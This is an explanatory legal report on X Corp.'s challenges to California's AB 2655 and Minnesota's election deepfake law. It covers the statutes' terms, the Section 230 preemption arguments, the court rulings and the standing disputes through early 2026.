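# X Corp.'s lawsuits against California's and Minnesota's election deepfake laws

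## The two laws and the federal limits on them

X Corp., which runs Elon Musk's social media platform X, has sued California and Minnesota over their laws on election deepfakes. A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has digitally made or altered so that it falsely appears to be a real record of what a person said or did. California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655) requires large platforms to remove or label certain deepfakes that users report. Minnesota Statutes section 609.771 makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes to influence an election. X Corp. argues that both laws violate the constitutional protection of free speech and conflict with Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

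### The Harris video

In the summer of 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as Mr Reagan, posted "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY", a fake campaign advertisement he made with AI. In it Harris, then running for president, appears to call herself a "diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet" and to admit that she may not know the first thing about running the country. Musk reposted the video on X that July, and Governor Gavin Newsom responded that it "should be illegal". On September 17, 2024, the day he signed AB 2655, Newsom said he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California". Both remarks appear in the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in the appeal over the California law, and X has an obvious interest in tying the law to the video.

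The bill predates the video, though, as an Assembly committee was already analyzing it in April 2024. Legislators had cruder frauds in mind. The findings in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2655* (2024) give as examples a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe, a fake video of an elections official admitting that voting machines are not secure, and an imitation of the governor's voice telling millions of people that their voting site has changed. A press release from the California State Assembly (2024) describes the targets as content "intended to defraud voters", with labels for "less malicious" material. The enacted text does not require an intent to defraud. Whether a platform must act depends on what the content shows and its likely effect, and the poster's motive matters only if it bears on whether the post is satire.

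### What California requires of platforms

AB 2655 applies to any public-facing website, app, social network, video platform, advertising network or search engine that had at least one million California users in the preceding 12 months. X accepts that the law covers it.

The central term, "materially deceptive content," means digitally created or modified audio or visual media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record of what it depicts. It covers more than deepfakes of people, since a fabricated picture of a broken voting machine would also qualify. Minor edits, such as changing the brightness or removing background noise, do not count.

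A platform must remove a post when all of the following are true:

1. Someone has reported the post through the tool that the platform must provide for California residents.
2. The post is materially deceptive and falsely portrays one of three kinds of people. For a candidate, the portrayal must be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. For an elections official, it must concern official election duties and be reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result. For an elected official, it must show something that influences a California election, with the same likely effect on confidence.
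3. The post went up between 120 days before an election and election day. If it concerns elections officials, the period runs to the 60th day after the election.
4. The platform knows that the post meets these requirements, or acts with reckless disregard for that fact, which means roughly that it ignores a serious risk of being wrong.

Within 36 hours of a report, the platform must tell the person who made it what action it has or has not taken. It must remove a qualifying post as soon as it determines that the post qualifies, and no later than 72 hours after the report. Once it has removed a post, it must also remove identical or substantially similar copies that it discovers or that others bring to its attention during the same period. A 2025 amendment, which Counsel Stack's *California § 20513* incorporates, did not change these removal duties in substance.

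The statute's "candidates" are people running for president, vice president, Congress, the state legislature and certain statewide offices. The term does not cover a mayor seeking re-election, although Common Cause, an advocacy group, illustrates the law with a deepfake of a local mayor taking a bribe just before election day. The removal duty also covers elected officials, including mayors, but only if the deepfake is likely to undermine confidence in the outcome of an election, and the fake bribe probably would not.

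A platform must label, rather than remove, reported content that would qualify for removal but was posted too early or too late, and other materially deceptive content in an advertisement or a communication about a candidate, voting, ballots or the count. The same knowledge requirement and 72-hour limit apply. The label on a video must read "This video has been manipulated and is not authentic", and users must be able to click it for an explanation. The labeling duty runs from six months before an election through election day, or through the 60th day afterward if the content concerns elections officials, voting equipment, the count or the electoral college.

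Satire and parody are exempt, but the statute does not define either term. News publications and broadcasters have their own exemptions, most of which require them to disclose that the content is fake. Candidates may post deepfakes of themselves if they add a prescribed disclosure.

Any California resident can report a post, but only candidates, certain officials and government lawyers can sue. A candidate, elected official or elections official who has reported a post may sue if the platform does not answer within 36 hours, does not act within 72 hours, or responds in a way that the candidate or official disagrees with. The attorney general and any district attorney or city attorney may sue without having reported anything. Plaintiffs can seek only a court order requiring the platform to remove or label the post or to provide a working reporting system. They must prove the violation by clear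 and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and courts must give these suits priority.

AB 2655 does not let anyone sue over a post that a platform wrongly removed or labeled. X Corp.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) emphasizes this and argues that platforms will always remove posts in close cases. The law is one-sided in this way, but it is less clear how strong the incentive to remove posts would be. The law provides for no damages or fines, so a platform that wrongly leaves a post up risks a lawsuit and an order to remove it. X could bear one such suit, but it has to consider thousands of reports during a campaign, any of which might lead to one.

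### What Minnesota makes a crime

The current Minnesota statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, applies to any "person" who disseminates a deepfake or agrees to disseminate one, and it does not mention platforms. The item must show speech or conduct that never happened, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it was real. Its production must depend substantially on technical means, which excludes human impersonators. The person depicted must not have consented to the dissemination, and the person spreading the deepfake must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.

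Legislators changed several other elements of the law in 2024, a year after passing it. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023) contains the earlier wording.

| Element | 2023 text | Text since the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows or reasonably should know that the item is a deepfake | Knows, or acts with reckless disregard about whether, the item is a deepfake |
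| Timing | Within 90 days before an election | Within 90 days before a party nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts before a primary or general election |
| Convicted candidates | No special rule | Forfeit the nomination or office and become ineligible for appointment to it |
| Broadcasters and cable systems | No exception | Exempt when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's deepfake |

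The most important change is to the knowledge requirement. Under the 2023 text, carelessness about whether a clip was real was enough if the person also meant to affect the election. Now a prosecutor has to show something closer to willful blindness. Under the new timing rule, there can also be a period between a convention and the start of absentee voting when the law does not apply.

Many accounts still describe the old version of Minnesota's law. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Elon Musk's X sues Minnesota over law to criminalize sharing election-related deepfakes* (2025) gives the period as 90 days before an election, a rule legislators had replaced a year earlier. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) refers to anyone who "widely shares" a deepfake, but neither version of the statute requires wide sharing.

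A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximums rise to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years. The attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted, or a candidate whom the deepfake injures or is likely to injure may also ask a court to stop anyone who is violating the law or appears about to.

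Minnesota's law has no reporting tool, deadline, labeling option or exemption for satire. According to Newsday, the state's position is that the statute's limited scope protects satire and parody. Presumably most of that protection comes from the realism requirement, under which a clip is not a deepfake if no reasonable person would believe it.

### Section 230

A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can be liable for it, much as the letter's author can. Section 230 stops courts from applying that rule to websites. Clause (c)(1) bars courts from treating an "interactive computer service", or anyone who uses one, as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else supplied. X is such a service, and its users' posts count as material from someone else. The protection does not cover material that the platform itself helped to create.

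Clause (c)(2)(B), which is narrower, protects a service from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. Filtering software is the standard example, and X argues that a button for reporting deepfakes is another.

Clause (e)(3) forbids any lawsuit or liability under state or local law that is "inconsistent with this section". This is an express form of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

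Section 230's exception for criminal law, clause (e)(1), covers only the enforcement of *federal* criminal statutes, so Minnesota cannot avoid Section 230 merely by making its law a criminal one. The state has to show that the prosecution would not treat the platform as the publisher of a user's post.

### The Harris video under each law

Suppose both laws are in force and Kohls posts the video on X ten days before a presidential election in which Harris is a candidate.

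In California, X has no duty to act until a resident reports the video. Most of the removal test is then easy to apply. Harris counts as a candidate, she never said the words, the date is well within the 120 days, and a clip in which she seems to call herself a puppet could plausibly lose her votes. The hard questions are whether a reasonable person would take the video for an authentic record and whether it is satire or parody. Someone who watches the whole video will probably get the joke, but someone who hears a few seconds while scrolling may not, and the statute does not specify which viewer to consider.

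According to X Corp., California's lawyers declined at oral argument to say whether the video was materially deceptive, saying only that one could argue it either way. They were discussing AB 2839, a separate California law aimed at people who distribute deceptive election media, but its definition of "materially deceptive" is nearly identical.

If X decides that the video is parody, it leaves the post up and informs the person who reported it within 36 hours. The attorney general could then sue, and so could Harris if she had reported the video herself. Even if the judge disagreed that the video was parody, X would have a decent defense, because an honest and reasonable mistake is hard to describe as reckless disregard. If X decides that the video is not parody, it has to remove the post within 72 hours of the report and then take down any copies it finds. A label would not be enough this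 close to the election, though it would have been if Kohls had posted the video five months before. Kohls would have no claim under AB 2655 over the removal.

In Minnesota, a prosecutor must prove a crime, and nobody has to report anything. Much of the case against Kohls is simple. He made the video, so he knew it was fake. Harris did not consent, and absentee voting would be under way. The prosecutor would still have to prove that he meant to injure Harris's candidacy or influence the result, and that the video was realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. The word "PARODY" in the title helps to prove that anyone who reposted the video knew it was fake, but it also makes it harder to argue that a reasonable viewer would have believed it.

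The case against X itself looks much weaker. A prosecutor would have to show that hosting a user's video amounts to disseminating it, that X knew or recklessly ignored that the video was a deepfake, and that X, not just Kohls, intended to affect the election. A user's complaint might show that X knew the video was a deepfake, but would not prove intent.

X would raise Section 230 in both states. Clause (c)(1) protects users as well as providers, so someone who only reposted the video, as Musk did, could try the same defense, but Kohls could not because the video is his own.

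### The two lawsuits

Kohls sued first, challenging AB 2655 and AB 2839 in federal court in Sacramento on September 17, 2024, the day Newsom signed AB 2655 (Pollard, 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta*). X Corp. sued Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber over AB 2655 on November 14, 2024. It asked the court to declare that the law violates the free speech guarantees of the federal and California constitutions, that Section 230 preempts it, and that it is unconstitutionally vague. It also sought preliminary and permanent injunctions against enforcing the law. Judge John Mendez merged the cases that December. Bonta and Weber agreed to hold off on enforcement during the litigation, and in August 2025 Mendez barred them from enforcing AB 2655 against X Corp. on Section 230 grounds.

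X sued Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison on April 23, 2025 (PacerMonitor, 2025). It made much the same requests as in its California suit, seeking a permanent injunction and declarations that the statute violates the First Amendment and Minnesota's constitution, is too vague, and is precluded by Section 230 (The Star, *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns*, 2025). In a statement quoted by Fortune, state senator Erin Maye Quade called the law "clear and precise" and the lawsuit "petty, misguided". In December 2025, a judge denied X an early ruling because the company had not shown standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

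## Whether federal platform immunity overrides California's law

Judge Mendez decided X's case against California on Section 230 alone. The state's appeal, which depends on the same provision, is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), that court explained that clause (c)(1) bars a state-law claim if the defendant is an interactive computer service, the material came from someone else, and the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that material. California concedes that X is such a service and that the posts come from its users. The parties dispute whether a duty to remove or label a user's post treats X as the post's publisher.

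### X's argument

X Corp. argues that AB 2655 makes platforms liable for acting as publishers in a way the state dislikes. A publisher reviews what other people submit, perhaps edits it, and decides whether to print it. A platform with a qualifying post can comply only by removing or labeling it, and X regards labeling as a kind of editing. X's main authority is *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit asked whether the duty at issue comes from the defendant's "status or conduct as a publisher".

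X also argues that the law would force it to make a huge number of difficult decisions. Users publish roughly 170 billion posts a year on X. In the first half of 2024, they reported content to the company about 224 million times, or about 1.2 million times a day. X counts at least 866 candidates in the 2026 election cycle, a figure Mendez adopted.

A platform generally has no duty to assess a post until someone reports it, so the total number of posts is a poor measure of the work involved. The 224 million reports were not limited to election deepfakes, and nobody knows how many reports AB 2655 would generate. The 866 "candidates" include county and city clerks, whom the law classes as elections officials. X's breakdown lists 328 candidates and 539 clerks, one more than the total X gives. It also assumes only two candidates per race, which understates the number in primaries that have more.

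The decisions could still be hard. In April 2024 the Assembly's elections committee warned that a platform would need to know who was a candidate, when that person would be on the ballot, and whether the person had actually said the words. These facts are easy to establish for a presidential nominee but much harder for a little-known legislative candidate.

X cites as an example a five-second clip that the account Kamala HQ posted in August 2024. In it, JD Vance, then running for vice president, says that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union and that "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stops just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". Vance said every word in the clip, but the cut changes his meaning. A reviewer would have at most 72 hours to decide whether the clip portrays him as saying something he did not say.

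X's claim to immunity does not depend on such cases, though, because a law that requires X to remove an obvious fake still requires it to remove a user's post.

### What the Ninth Circuit has allowed

The Ninth Circuit does not treat Section 230 as protection against every lawsuit that involves user content. In most of its leading cases, it has let some claims proceed and barred others.

| Case | Claim that could proceed | Claim that Section 230 barred |
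|---|---|---|
| *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) | Yahoo broke a promise to remove fake profiles that a woman's former boyfriend had posted | Yahoo was negligent in failing to remove them |
| *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) | A modeling website failed to warn a user about men it knew were using the site to find victims | None at issue |
| *Calise v. Meta* (2024) | Meta broke its contractual promises about scam advertisements | Meta violated California's unfair competition law by running them |
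| *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) | An anonymous messaging app falsely promised to unmask and ban abusive users | The app's design was defective |
| *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025) | Twitter failed to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and its reporting tool was badly designed | Twitter benefited from sex trafficking and violated child pornography laws by leaving videos up |

A claim can survive when it rests on a promise the company made. Yahoo did not have to promise Barnes anything, but once it did, the court could enforce the promise without treating Yahoo as a publisher. A claim can also survive when the company could have met its duty without changing or removing anyone's posts, as the modeling website could have done by sending a warning.

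AB 2655's removal duty fits neither pattern, because X made no promise to California and can meet the duty only by removing posts. *Doe 1* is especially difficult for the state because Section 230 protected Twitter from liability for leaving up videos of the plaintiffs, even though they said the company had refused to take down those specific videos.

Labeling is a closer question because a label contains the platform's words, not the user's, and leaves the original video intact. California could compare it to the warning in *Internet Brands*. But the website in that case could have warned its users without reviewing or changing any post, whereas AB 2655 requires a platform to evaluate a particular video and attach a notice to it. That probably makes labeling more like editing, though I don't expect every judge to agree.

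### California's answers

California filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026. The state argues that AB 2655 creates a statutory obligation for all platforms, whether common law would class them as publishers or distributors, according to MLex's *California asks US appeals court to allow election communications law to go* (2026).

Defamation law distinguishes publishers, such as newspapers, from distributors, such as bookstores. Unlike a publisher, a distributor is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what was in the material it distributed. California reads Section 230 as barring courts from treating a platform as a publisher, but leaving states free to impose duties that would also apply to a distributor. The state points out that it can forbid a bookstore from knowingly selling child sexual abuse material. AB 2655 similarly applies only after someone reports a post, and only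 if the platform knows the law covers the post or recklessly disregards that fact.

X replies that the law goes beyond distributor liability because recklessness is not knowledge. This argument is weak because a distributor with reason to know can also be liable. X's better argument is that most federal appeals courts to consider the question have held that clause (c)(1) protects distributors as well. The Ninth Circuit has never formally decided the point, so California can still contest it. But the state would have to explain why Twitter was immune in *Doe 1* after it had allegedly refused to remove the videos.

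California argues that publishers make choices, and that its law does not penalize an editorial choice because platforms must act on any reported post that qualifies, whatever they think of it. In a passage that X quotes, the state writes that platforms "have no editorial discretion about whether to remove or label material" covered by the law.

X answers that someone still has to decide whether the post qualifies, and the Vance clip shows that this can take judgment. It also argues that taking away a publisher's choice regulates publishing. Otherwise a state could order platforms to remove all "defamatory" posts and avoid Section 230 by saying the platforms had no choice. This argument seems right, and it is the most serious problem with California's position. Under that position, the more completely a law dictated what platforms must remove, the safer it would be from Section 230, which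 Congress passed partly to let platforms moderate for themselves.

The state also argues that AB 2655 does not make platforms monitor what users post, since they can wait for reports. X disputes this because, once a platform has removed a post, it must use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify and remove copies. The text is ambiguous. The duty arises "upon discovering or being alerted to" a copy, which suggests that platforms need not search for copies, but a platform that never searched would seem to have no use for techniques to identify them.

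A favorable reading of that clause probably won't be enough for California. The Ninth Circuit has treated a duty to monitor content or a duty to remove it as a sign that a claim targets publishing. In *Calise*, it described removing third-party content as "quintessential" publisher conduct.

Finally, California contends that any penalty comes from a platform's failure to obey a statute, not from its decisions as a publisher. On this view, the statute would create a duty separate from publishing, as Yahoo's promise did in *Barnes*. But unlike a promise, a state law binds a company without its consent. Clause (e)(3) also expressly overrides inconsistent state laws, and it would have little effect if a state could avoid it simply by passing a statute. The Ninth Circuit barred statutory claims, among others, in *Calise* and *Doe 1*.

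The state cites *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), in which another federal appeals court allowed a claim under a sex-trafficking statute. The plaintiffs accused Salesforce of selling business software to a company that it knew or should have known was involved in trafficking. Salesforce could have avoided liability by refusing to sell the software, without moderating any posts. *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2024) is a closer comparison. It concerned a Texas law that required platforms to filter certain content from minors' accounts. Texas argued that liability came from disobeying the law, not from the content. A federal trial judge rejected the argument, saying that it would nullify Section 230.

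X's reasoning would also seem to threaten other California statutes that require platforms to remove child sexual abuse material and advertisements for unlicensed hemp products. X says that these laws are not at issue and do not involve complicated judgments about political content, but clause (c)(1) has no exception for simple removal duties.

The state also cites the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. That comparison is less of a problem for X because Congress, unlike California, can make exceptions to federal platform immunity.

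### The reporting tool

X separately argues that clause (c)(2)(B) protects the tool that AB 2655 requires platforms to provide for reporting deepfakes. X says the tool is a technical means of restricting access, because a report can lead to a post's removal. Under the law, the state could sue a platform whose tool did not satisfy officials.

California replies that the tool only lets users report a post, not block it, and that the law then determines what must happen to the post. X points to *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit applied the clause to security software that blocked another company's programs. But Kaspersky's software did the blocking itself, and the company was sued for providing it, whereas a platform sued under AB 2655 would be sued for providing too little. The clause fits that situation poorly, and this looks like the weaker of X's two Section 230 arguments.

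The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe 1* could matter a good deal if the court reviews each provision of AB 2655 separately. Berg (2025), in *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X*, reported that the court let the claim over defective reporting design go ahead. If a platform can be liable for a bad reporting tool, California can argue that a state may require a good one. X would answer that AB 2655's reporting tool exists only to trigger removal and labeling, and so must be preempted along with those requirements.

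### The August 2025 ruling

Mendez accepted both of X's Section 230 arguments on August 5, 2025. Ruling from the bench, he granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, to X and Rumble, a video platform that had also sued. He found that removing posts is publishing, that labeling resembles editing because it changes how a post appears, and that the reporting duty depends on the removal and labeling duties. He also held that clause (c)(2)(B) independently bars the reporting duty.

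The judge struck down the whole law because "No parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted," according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). In his view, AB 2655 would replace the platforms' own moderation systems with the state's and expose platforms to lawsuits if they fell short. He also agreed that, to avoid liability, platforms would remove too much content, which would harm the public.

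Before California's legislature passed the bill, its Senate Judiciary Committee said that a Section 230 challenge was likely and acknowledged that the bill could make platforms liable for failing to block users' content. The warning is embarrassing for California, but it carries little legal weight, because legislators can pass a bill they expect someone to challenge, and courts decide for themselves whether federal law overrides it.

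The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) entered judgment for X and Rumble on August 20 and permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against them. The judgment covers only the two platforms, although Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) had reported that the content creators in the case also won. Judge Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment or is too vague.

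That left Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another content creator, Kelly Chang Rickert. They settled the immediate issue with California in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. According to X's brief, the state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any interactive computer service that has immunity under Section 230(c), and the court did not need to rule on the creators' free speech claims. Mendez approved the agreement on August 28.

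The agreement therefore appears to apply much more broadly than the injunction. Facebook and YouTube did not sue, but they are also interactive computer services. Their position is less secure than X's because they would be relying on a promise California made to other parties.

### The appeal

California appealed on September 19, 2025, in the case now called *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138. The challengers filed their answering briefs on March 11, 2026. X's brief is almost entirely about Section 230. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), also filed for Rickert and Kohls, defends the Section 230 ruling too. According to a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which filed Kohls's original lawsuit, the other challengers also ask the court to find the law unconstitutional on free speech grounds. X joins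 any such request. The Ninth Circuit could therefore uphold the result even if it disagreed with Mendez about Section 230.

Outside groups filed eleven briefs supporting the challengers, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X. The groups include the technology trade association NetChoice (2026), the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), and the free speech organization Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), which filed jointly with TechFreedom. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the law would make it harder for journalists to gather and publish information online, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs*. Campaign Legal Center (2025), which works on election law, filed a brief supporting California in the trial court in June 2025.

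The plaintiffs in *Doe 1* have asked the Supreme Court to review the part of their case that they lost. X Corp.'s *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed on April 13, defends the Ninth Circuit's reading of clause (c)(1) as a longstanding consensus. A Supreme Court decision narrowing that reading could help California, because its appeal depends on the same clause.

The last known filings in *Babylon Bee v. Bonta* date from March 2026. At that point the Ninth Circuit had not ruled, and California still could not enforce AB 2655 against X or Rumble.

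## Whether X may challenge Minnesota's law in court

Minnesota's law applies only to those who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X sued before anyone had tried to enforce it against the company. X must therefore show that the law threatens it before a judge will consider whether the law is valid. X did not face this obstacle in California, where it obtained a ruling on Section 230, because AB 2655 plainly applies to the company.

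### Suing before a prosecution

A plaintiff has standing in federal court only if it can show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and that a favorable ruling would probably remedy. People can challenge a criminal law without first breaking it and being charged. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed these pre-enforcement challenges by plaintiffs who intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and who face a credible threat of prosecution.

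The word "arguably" helps plaintiffs, who need not prove that a jury would convict them. But a judge must still interpret the statute, and if it clearly does not cover what the plaintiff plans to do, the plaintiff has no reason to fear prosecution under it and cannot sue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls this test "forgiving" but still a real limit on who can sue.

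### Kohls and Franson go first

That order came in a suit by Kohls, who made the Harris video, and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. They sued Ellison and the county attorney of Douglas County, where Franson lives, on September 27, 2024, about seven months before X filed its suit. They argued that the Minnesota law violated the First Amendment and was too vague. The county attorney had not investigated anyone under the law.

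On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that Kohls lacked standing. He had put "PARODY" in his video titles and added a notice that the sound or images were edited or computer-generated. Provinzino concluded that no reasonable person would mistake a video with those warnings for a real recording, so the statute did not cover it.

Franson did have standing, because she had reposted the Harris video from Musk's account, where it appeared without the warnings. To keep her out of court, Minnesota argued that the video was too implausible to fool a reasonable person even without the warnings. This was an awkward argument, because it meant that the state's deepfake law did not cover one of the best-known examples of what such laws are meant to stop. The judge pointed out that Newsom, U.S. Senator Amy Klobuchar and the leader of the advocacy group Public Citizen had all considered Musk's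 version realistic.

Franson still did not get a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. She had voted for the law in May 2023 but did not ask for an injunction until October 2024. Provinzino held that this delay undercut any claim that she urgently needed one, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The judge also excluded a declaration by one of the state's experts, Jeff Hancock, who had used ChatGPT and cited an article that did not exist, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls and Franson. The exclusion did not affect the outcome, because Hancock's evidence concerned the free speech question.

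### X's early motion

Kohls and Franson had already appealed when X sued in April 2025. On July 3, the court paused X's claims under the First and Fourteenth Amendments because of that appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*. The court let X go ahead with its Section 230 claim, which Kohls and Franson had not raised. It invited both sides to seek judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based essentially on the complaint and the answer to it. If neither side did so within 30 days, the whole case would stop until the appeals court ruled.

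X filed its motion in August, the same month it won on Section 230 in California. The motion gave X a chance at a second quick win, but it also required X to establish standing from its pleadings alone.

Provinzino ruled on December 2, 2025 that X had not done so. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, a blog post by Goldman, a law professor who regards Minnesota's statute as censorship, contains the longest published extracts from the decision. X had mentioned its own detection technology and its "partnerships with third parties", but the judge found no evidence that either had ever alerted the company to a deepfake. She therefore could not conclude that X spreads deepfakes knowingly or recklessly.

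The judge also found no sign that X spreads deepfakes to hurt a candidate or affect an election. X's lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument", she wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The statute also covers agreements to disseminate a deepfake, but the judge saw nothing in X's Terms of Service to suggest that the company or its users make such agreements for that purpose.

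X could probably show knowledge, since at least one of the millions of reports it receives very likely concerned an election deepfake, but those reports would not help it show intent.

### How Community Notes counted against X

Community Notes are corrections and context that X's users write and X displays with a post. X's complaint lists them among the "robust policies and features" that X says can deal with problematic content instead of government regulation, according to FOX 9's *Elon Musk's 'X Corp.' sues MN over constitutionality of political deepfake law*. This supports X's free speech claim, since a state that wants to restrict political speech may have to explain why a milder remedy would not work.

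The same point hurt X's case for standing. Provinzino took X's account of Community Notes, comments and replies to mean that the company plays an "uninvolved, backseat role" and leaves users to sort out what is fake. She called X "agnostic" about why people post deepfakes. She added that even if X knew about a particular deepfake, its Terms of Service make clear that it does not endorse the poster's intent.

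Community Notes might help X in one way. A note identifying a clip as fake is some evidence that X knew or had good reason to suspect that the clip was fake, and a prosecutor could use the note to prove knowledge or recklessness. But displaying a correction beside a fake also makes X look even less like a company trying to mislead voters.

### Which claims survived

News accounts of the December ruling conflict. MediaPost reported that the judge threw out the Section 230 claim and did not address the First Amendment. Weld wrote that the judge denied X's request for a favorable ruling. FindLaw reported that the judge dismissed X's Fourteenth Amendment claim and left the First Amendment claim pending but paused.

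FindLaw's account does not seem to fit the rest of the case. The July order had paused the Fourteenth Amendment claim along with the First Amendment one, and X's motion was about Section 230. FindLaw probably confused the two claims. The difference between the other accounts matters less than it seems, because a dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether a claim is right, and X has since amended its complaint. On either account, Provinzino did not decide whether Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law or whether the law violates free speech.

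### X's case for an early ruling

X's best argument is that the law causes harm before any prosecution. As in its California case, X expects platforms to "err on the side of removing" content, according to its complaint as quoted by the Star Tribune. If X had to wait for a criminal charge before challenging the law, the removed posts would stay down in the meantime, probably until after the election they were about.

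X can also argue that the intent requirement protects it less than it appears to, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent by inference. If X received hundreds of reports about a fake video a week before an election and left it up, a prosecutor who disliked the company might ask a jury to infer that X wanted the video to affect the election, and might point to Musk's political posts. X would have a good defense, but would have to make it in a criminal trial.

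Other officials and private individuals can also go to court under the statute, and they are free to read it more broadly than Ellison does.

Ellison was the only defendant when X filed its complaint, according to PacerMonitor. An order against him might not stop a county attorney or a candidate from taking X to court, so the more X emphasizes the threat from them, the more a judge may wonder whether a ruling against Ellison would remedy it. X's argument about removals would be stronger if it could identify posts it took down because of the Minnesota law.

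### Minnesota's case for waiting

Minnesota responds that the legislature wrote the law for people who spread deepfakes to affect elections, and X says it is not one of them. Ellison argued that X's pleadings did not show that the company had ever acted with the intent the statute requires. If so, a prosecutor could not convict X, and there is no threat of prosecution for a federal court to remove. A prosecutor who charged X anyway would have to overcome both the lack of intent and X's Section 230 defense.

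Federal judges apply the standing rules strictly when a plaintiff asks them to strike down a law. Otherwise, any company could ask a court to review a criminal law that it merely disliked.

Ellison's argument gives X some protection, because his office would find it awkward to prosecute X for simply hosting a user's deepfake after telling a federal court that X has not shown the necessary intent. But arguing that X has failed to prove it is at risk does not commit the office to never prosecuting it, and X wants the law struck down.

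### The trouble with being neutral

X's two main arguments are in tension. Its Section 230 claim is strongest if X hosts other people's posts and has no stake in what they say. But to have standing, X must be a plausible defendant under a statute that punishes only people who do have a stake. The more neutral X says it is, the less it seems to be at risk under the statute. Because the law depends on intent, a platform that openly campaigned for one party would, oddly, find it easier to get into court.

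X can meet this test without confessing to a crime, because the statute need only *arguably* cover its conduct. X could describe particular deepfakes that it left up after users reported them, say that it will do the same again, and explain how a prosecutor might infer intent from those decisions. A contract to run a campaign's advertisement would also fit the statute's language about agreements better than the Terms of Service do, although the advertiser's wish to win votes would not automatically count as X's.

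On the pleadings X had filed by December 2025, Minnesota had the better argument on standing. X had described its general policies without connecting them to any post that might put it at legal risk, and its lawyer's concession about intent left the judge little basis for finding standing. A platform might still be able to show standing to challenge the law.

### The Eighth Circuit's decision

The appeals court ruled in Kohls and Franson's case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, on February 9, 2026. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), writing for three judges, agreed with Provinzino on every point she had decided.

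Kohls also argued that he had standing because he posted some videos without a parody label, but he had given the trial court no evidence of such videos. He further argued that the law would reduce his income by deterring other people from sharing his work. The court noted that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and that Kohls had not shown that the law had deterred anyone or cost him money.

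Franson kept her standing but lost because she had delayed. She argued that the delay should be measured from July 2024, when the amendments took effect. Colloton replied that the amendments changed only the timing and penalty provisions, and that the basic prohibition had applied to her since May 2023. This is not quite accurate, because legislators also tightened the knowledge requirement, as Provinzino's order had recorded. The error probably didn't affect the outcome, since that change gave Franson less to fear from the law.

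She also argued that delay should not matter when free speech is at stake. The court disagreed, citing a Supreme Court decision that calls for reasonable diligence even in First Amendment cases. Her lawyers had said at oral argument that they wanted guidance on the constitutional claims, but the judges declined to give any.

In March, Kohls and Franson asked the full court to rehear the case. In their petition (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026), they object that the statute covers videos based on how realistic they are and has no exception for accompanying labels. The word "parody" was in the title of Kohls's video, not in the video itself. Their objection is fair, because titles get lost when people repost a clip, as happened with Musk's post, and a prosecutor might not feel bound by a generous reading that the court adopted to decide who could sue. The Eighth Circuit denied the petition.

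### What the decision changed for X

The decision ended the appeal that had led the court to pause X's constitutional claims, but it contained nothing X could use to argue those claims. Kohls and Franson's case is now on hold for possible coordination with X's, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

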